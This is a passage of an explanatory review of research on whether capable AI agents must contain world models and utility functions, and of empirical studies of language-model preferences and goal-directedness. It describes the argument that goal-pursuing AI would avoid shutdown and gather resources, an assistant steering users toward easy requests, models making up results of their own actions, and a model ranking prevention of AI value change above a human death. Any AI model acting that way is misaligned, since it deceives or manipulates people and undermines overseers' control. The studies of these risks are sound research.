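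Suppose a robot can pull a sticky drawer, which opens with an unknown probability on each pull. An experimenter tells it either to raise its left arm and then get at most k openings in ten pulls, or to raise its right arm and then get more than k. The robot must choose an arm before the first pull. If the true probability is 0.3, the probability of two or fewer openings is 0.38, and the probability of three or fewer is 0.65. So an optimal robot raises its right arm when k is 0, 1 or 2, and its left arm when k is 3 or more. Just from the value of k at which the robot switches arms, the experimenter can infer that the drawer's probability of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With a thousand pulls, the range would be about 0.001 wide.

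Here we use the known goal and the switch to work out a probability, whereas for the trip to Bangkok we used known probabilities and the point of indifference to work out a utility.

A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place. If δ is 0.4, for example, it could switch at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60 per cent of the best available chance, 0.62. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probability P̂ is at most

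|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Even if a robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, its behaviour reveals the chance to within about 0.02 when n is 10,001. Rare events are harder to estimate, because the limit can exceed the probability itself. When n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the limit for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.005, five times that probability.

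The experiments used agents trained on random trajectories through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well when average regret was low.

Although the experimenter never has to watch the drawer, he does have to know that the robot is competent, and he would normally learn that by watching it pull drawers. So the theorem is more useful for showing what competence involves than for avoiding measurements of the world. Richens and colleagues use the theorem to argue against a view associated with Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. They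 conclude that no agent can become general without learning a world model, whatever the training method.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

A robot that cares only about the next step can be optimal with much less knowledge. If it wants the drawer open immediately, it only needs to know that pulling works better than pushing. Pulling is the correct choice whether the two actions work 30 and 10 per cent of the time or 90 and 89 per cent. The experimenter therefore learns which action is better but not how often it works. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can't give the experimenter any useful limit on the probabilities. The experimenter learns more from the goals with many pulls because they make the robot compare the unknown chance with a count, which provides a scale for estimating that chance.

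Even a far-sighted agent of this kind may know less than the gardener. It needs to predict how the whole state will change after each action, but if the vent and the frost always change in the same step, it doesn't need to know which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to an altered environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### Coin tosses, hidden states and memory

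The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption if δ is below 1/2. Without some such limit, the result would fail for a robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise and then does its best. The robot carries out the command half the time whatever k is, which is always at least half the best possible rate, but its choice of arm reveals nothing about the drawer. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough for a deterministic agent.

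If an agent can't see the whole state, different hidden mechanisms may produce exactly the same observations, so its behaviour can't always identify the true one. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks instead what the agent's memory must contain. Suppose a robot has to bet on whether a drawer will open, and two histories lead it to the same drawer, which opens with probability 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second. If the robot's memory is the same after both histories, it bets on "open" with the same probability q. It therefore bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second. That bet succeeds 20 per cent of the time instead of 80, a shortfall of 75 per cent, so the robot's average shortfall over the two histories is 37.5 per cent whatever q is. If we observe a smaller average shortfall, its memory must differ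 between the two histories.

Nayebi assumes only a limit on average regret over a set of tests, and adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions the tests don't cover. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* also looks at memory, in agents that aren't told which task or environment they face. These agents see only their own history, so any information they have about the environment must be in what they remember of that history.

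Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, drop the requirement of generality and consider a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. If the environment has n states and m actions, and every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n·log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This is because swapping action labels turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is, so each of the mⁿ policies is best in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, very little for an environment that takes 1,900 independent numbers to describe.

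A table that lists one of five actions for each of 20 states also takes about 46 bits to write down. So when we know the policy is optimal, everything in the table is information about the environment. A table of random actions is just as long but contains no information about the environment.

### A recoverable model, a stored model and a goal

It is easy to slide from "we can recover a model from this system's behaviour" to "the system uses a model", and from there to "the system has a utility function". The theorems support these claims to different degrees:

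| | Can someone recover a model from behaviour? | Must the system store one? | Must it have a single utility function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's repaired theorem | Yes, the probabilities | Yes, in some code | The theorem assumes one |
| Virgo and colleagues | An observer can attribute one, perhaps a trivial one | No | No, the observer chooses the goal |
| Richens and Everitt | Yes, a causal model | No | The theorem assumes a known one |
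| Richens and colleagues | Yes, the transition probabilities | No | No, someone supplies each goal |
| Nayebi | Yes, if the agent sees the whole state | Its memory must keep the distinctions that the tests examine | No, the tests supply the goals |

The lookup table shows that recovering a model from a system doesn't establish that the system contains one. Suppose someone writes down the robot's best action for every command and every history. The experimenter could run the drawer test on this table and get the same answer, 0.3, though no part of the table represents that number or predicts anything. The table also passes Nayebi's memory test, because it looks up the entire history. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or whether it plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the 2024 theorem likewise leaves open whether the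 agent represents the causal model at all.

Finding out whether a system has an internal model requires looking inside it. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity represented the board. When the researchers changed this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position, even for kinds of position absent from its training. This is much better evidence of an internal model than good predictions alone, although it concerns the current state of the board and not how actions change it.

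The theorems establish no more than this about goals, because they take the goals as given. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while other methods infer a goal from a policy and a model. Their own method infers a model from a policy and a goal. If we know only the policy, we may be unable to infer either the model or the goal. For example, the gardener's switch at q = 1/2 fits a frost risk of 0.5 with a loss of 4 as well as it fits a risk of 0.25 with a loss of 8. The experimenter could find out which is right by producing frost himself at known probabilities, since she would start covering the seedlings at a probability of 1/4 in the first case and 1/8 in the second. But this works only if he assumes that she is trying to save the seedlings and is good at it, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish such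 assumptions.

The robot may have no lasting preference for the experimenter to find. It will try to get at most three openings or more than three, depending on the command. Its knowledge of the drawer is the same either way, and the more commands it can carry out, the more he can learn about that knowledge. But each goal comes from the command, so he can't learn from the robot's success which outcome it would pursue without one.

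## What the difference means for predicting AI agents

If a robot takes its goals from commands, we can predict a good deal about it from the command. Many researchers worry more about AI systems that might have goals of their own, and some have tried to show from a system's intelligence alone that it would have them. In a reply to Grace, Shah set out a version of this argument that he used to hear. With the reason Grace gives for its last step, it goes like this:

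1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
2. A system that intelligent will meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because breaking them leads to avoidable losses.
3. We can therefore model it as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. It will therefore pursue goals, and will gather resources and avoid being switched off, since these help with almost any goal.
5. It will be better at achieving its goals than we are at achieving ours, so we are in serious danger if the two conflict.

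Thornley disputes that such a system would meet all the conditions. But even if it did, the argument would fail, because being able to model a system as an expected-utility maximiser is no reason to expect it to pursue goals. We can model any system that way, including one that only twitches, by choosing a utility function that assigns the highest utility to whatever it does.

The danger comes from optimisation, when a system keeps bringing about a result we don't want even though we try to stop it. To conclude that an expected-utility maximiser will do this, we must also assume that its utility depends on fairly simple features of the world and that its beliefs are accurate enough for its plans to work. An AI whose utility is highest when it owns all the world's copper, but which is certain that it already does, can maximise expected utility by doing nothing.

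An AI system could also be dangerous without being an expected-utility maximiser. A virus has no preferences, yet it can spread through a population that is trying hard to stop it. So the failure of this argument doesn't show that AI is safe.

Shah thinks the argument works if we assume from the start that the system cares about something, and that what it cares about is probably simple. But then we have assumed that the system has goals instead of showing that it does. He didn't expect his objection to change anyone's forecast much, unless the forecast rested entirely on the theorem.

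### Pressure towards coherence

Grace objected that Shah had asked only what coherence logically implies. A pressure towards coherence could make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also pointed out that incoherent preferences can produce behaviour that looks coherent from outside.

Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. The user now pays $1 a week more than at first, but can't use the gym during the day or attend the morning classes. An observer could find a utility function that is highest for exactly this series of purchases. But if the assistant actually weighs better memberships against money, and weighs them differently each time, then it, its makers and its user all have a reason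 to change how it decides.

Grace expects the reformed assistant to resemble the old one, but to put a consistent price on an upgrade. She thinks it is much less likely to end up valuing that exact series of purchases. The reformed assistant would also be more effective because it would waste less money, just as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who alternate and reverse each other's policies.

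AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists conditions for this pressure to make an agent reform itself. The agent has to notice the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, and be able to change its own preferences. It also has to treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing the money was fine because it approved of every step. Grace does not claim to know how often these conditions hold, but she notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

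Shah accepted most of this. He and Grace agreed to distinguish having goals weakly, which means being drawn towards something at least sometimes, from having them strongly, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments give a system that has goals weakly a reason to have them strongly. Shah doubted that an intelligent system must have goals even weakly. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions in a specialist field, would not care about anything, and he questioned whether the language model GPT-3 did. They both thought that the pressure probably doesn't affect a system with no goals, and that its strength in other systems is unclear.

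Ngo was more sceptical. He said he didn't know what it meant to claim that anything with weak goals has a reason to become an expected-utility maximiser, because nobody had explained which features inside a real system count as its preferences. Another researcher hoped to solve this by allowing only utility functions that fit some assumptions about how minds work. Ngo replied that early AI research based on symbols and rules had mainly tried to translate a mind's concepts into mathematics and had failed badly at it, though he admitted that the comparison was loose.

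### Should expected utility be the standard for AI?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a broader philosophical case against this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that expected-utility theory is a poor tool for predicting AI systems and a poor target for designing them.

One of their reasons is that obeying the axioms can take too much computation. They cite a 2022 result by Camara that, on standard assumptions, no fast method can make choices that obey the axioms for many utility functions. An agent with limited computing power can then either approximate the best choices and break the axioms, or obey the axioms and not even come close to the best result by its original utility function. In such cases, pressure to succeed could make an agent less coherent.

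Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest basing predictions about AI systems on something more specific than rationality. We could study what a particular training method tends to produce, which kinds of system are likely to sell or spread, or what a system can work out with the computing power it has.

They also think that designers should not aim for agents with a single utility function covering everything. Suppose an assistant gets a score for how well it carries out each request, and its utility is the sum of its scores:

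U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T),

where s is the state of the world and c is the request in force at the time. If it averages 0.9 on easy requests and 0.5 on hard ones, ten easy requests are worth 9 and ten hard ones are worth 5. The assistant therefore has a reason to talk its user into asking only for easy things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant that ranks outcomes only when the series of requests is the same, and has no preference between one series and another. It would try hard at each request without trying to influence what the next one is. This builds on Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown, and they say that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems.

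Their last objection is to matching an AI system to people's preferences at all. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty and beauty, which they can't always weigh against each other, and their preferences change. A utility function may be good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to make the trade-offs. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead use standards for what a good assistant does, agreed by the people affected. This is a view about what developers should build, and training might still produce coherent agents, so we need to look at the systems themselves.

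### Fitting utility functions to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 language models, using short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes, in both orders, and asked which it would prefer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the formula

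P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

matched the model's answers as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root is 1, a gap of 1 in average utility means that the model picks x 84 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 98 per cent.

More capable models gave answers that fitted a utility function better. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) fell below 1 per cent. Random answers would form a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

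But a lack of circles is weak evidence of values. A program that always picks the description that comes first alphabetically never produces a circle, and a utility function fits its choices perfectly. The spacing of the fitted utilities also comes from how often a model changes its answer, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern measured spacing by an agent's attitude to risk. Gambles are therefore a more informative test. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in more capable models. There is no reason to expect the alphabet program to pass this test.

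The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict more than choices between two given options, although the questions were hypothetical.

The most widely quoted results were exchange rates. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If this preference were a fixed feature of the model, it would be alarming in any system that makes decisions about people.

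### The same question in a news article and on Reddit

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such features are fixed. They took 50 outcomes of the same kind and asked five models to choose between them in five settings. In one setting the model just answered, and in the others it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

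The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61 per cent of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings, and for a typical pair of outcomes the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The monetary value of a human life nearly doubled. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other settings.

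Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held after rewording and translation. Trhlik and colleagues agree that wording alone matters less than the setting. In a separate experiment on how one model ranked countries, rephrasing the question made a significant difference in 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the setting did in 37 per cent.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences change with the setting or stay fixed while the models write what they expect a Reddit user to say. We could keep a single utility function by counting "a life saved, in a school essay" and "a life saved, in a news article" as different outcomes, but Broome worried about splitting outcomes this way. The resulting function would fit the choices already made without predicting those in a sixth setting.

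*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that one model may contain several rankings. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer from each of three rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Each ranking is consistent, but overall the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. Random errors around a single ranking can't produce this cycle.

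In this study, seven models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. When choosing whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. If a model's choices come from a single ranking with equally noisy comparisons, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Nearly every set of answers broke this condition. Mazeika and colleagues' formula can break it too, because it lets some outcomes be noisier than others, but it can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete.

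A mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking. For the moral dilemmas, the number of rankings needed ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with about 2.6 for human answers. But nearly five were also needed to predict how OLMo 3 7B compared city populations. Those questions have right answers, so the different rankings are presumably different mistakes. Needing several rankings to predict a model's answers therefore doesn't show that the model has several sets of values.

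Newer work still finds that the method affects the result. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents every pair of moral violations in both orders, because models are known to favour an option for its position. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single utility function in dollars can reproduce models' numerical judgments of what people want. This matters because some systems use such judgments to make decisions on people's behalf.

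### Making models do what they choose

All these models only had to answer questions, without acting on their answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that stated preferences often differ from behaviour, in both people and language models, and finds that the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had each of 20 models carry out the task it picked. The strongest model they tested was GPT 5.4, which is no longer among the leading models.

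In one experiment, models choosing between a short and a long version of the same job chose the short one more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and nearly all of them most preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

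This is better evidence about behaviour, but it comes from choices that someone offered the model. A model that picks metaphor tasks over sorting tasks may do nothing to get metaphor tasks when no one offers them. Wang and colleagues also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect.

### Does a model try as hard as it can?

Success at a task depends on ability as well as effort, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as

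GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result).

For example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 17 cm. If it achieves 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does the best it can with those measurements.

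Everitt and colleagues first tested how well eight models could estimate a block's height, and then gave them larger tasks that included this step. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent each time. Averaging four measurements of an 8 cm block would reduce the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.4 cm. Every model took fewer measurements in the larger tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then went ahead without them and built a worse tower than it could have.

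Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and telling them to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property of the models. The tests covered models from 2025 or earlier and excluded reasoning models because they often made up the results of their own actions. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal well, such as keeping its answers short.

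A model can even succeed while something irrelevant attracts it, and we couldn't tell this from its success rate alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, it still reached the goal 99 per cent of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

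### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a powerful system goes wrong, it might pursue the wrong goal or it might just blunder. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and safety questionnaires.

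The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger this share became. This was true even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that steps downhill on a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models' ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

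Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, even a very dependable optimiser can have a high error-incoherence, which is the share of its error due to variance. On their programming measure, a model that passes a test with probability p has an expected error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that passes nine times in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that always fails has zero. This relationship can't explain the effect of longer attempts on error-incoherence, since those scored about as well as shorter ones.

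Consistent errors also don't mean that a model has a wrong goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a false belief. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they think training had rewarded the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. The argument from coherence was meant as a warning about this case.

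### Four tests of the gym assistant

These studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models are more coherent, but they measure different things. Suppose researchers gave all four kinds of test to Grace's assistant:

| What they measure | What a high score would mean | What we still couldn't predict |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of stated choices | Its answers about gyms and money form a single ranking | What it buys when it has a bank card |
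| Consistency of chosen tasks | Offered two errands, it reliably picks the same kind | Whether it would seek out that errand when nobody offers it |
| Use of its abilities | Told to find a cheap gym, it searches as well as it can | What it does without instructions, or when another goal conflicts |
| Consistency of errors | It overpays in the same way every time | Whether it wants to overpay or has an old price list |

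Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between the values language models state and the actions they take.

None of the four tests measures optimisation in Flint's sense, because none checks whether the assistant reaches the same result after someone interferes. Researchers could check this by cancelling the membership, changing the prices or telling the assistant to stop, then seeing whether the user still ends up with a membership. They would need to test several settings, since an assistant that accepts interference while chatting with its user might not accept it while managing a company's accounts.
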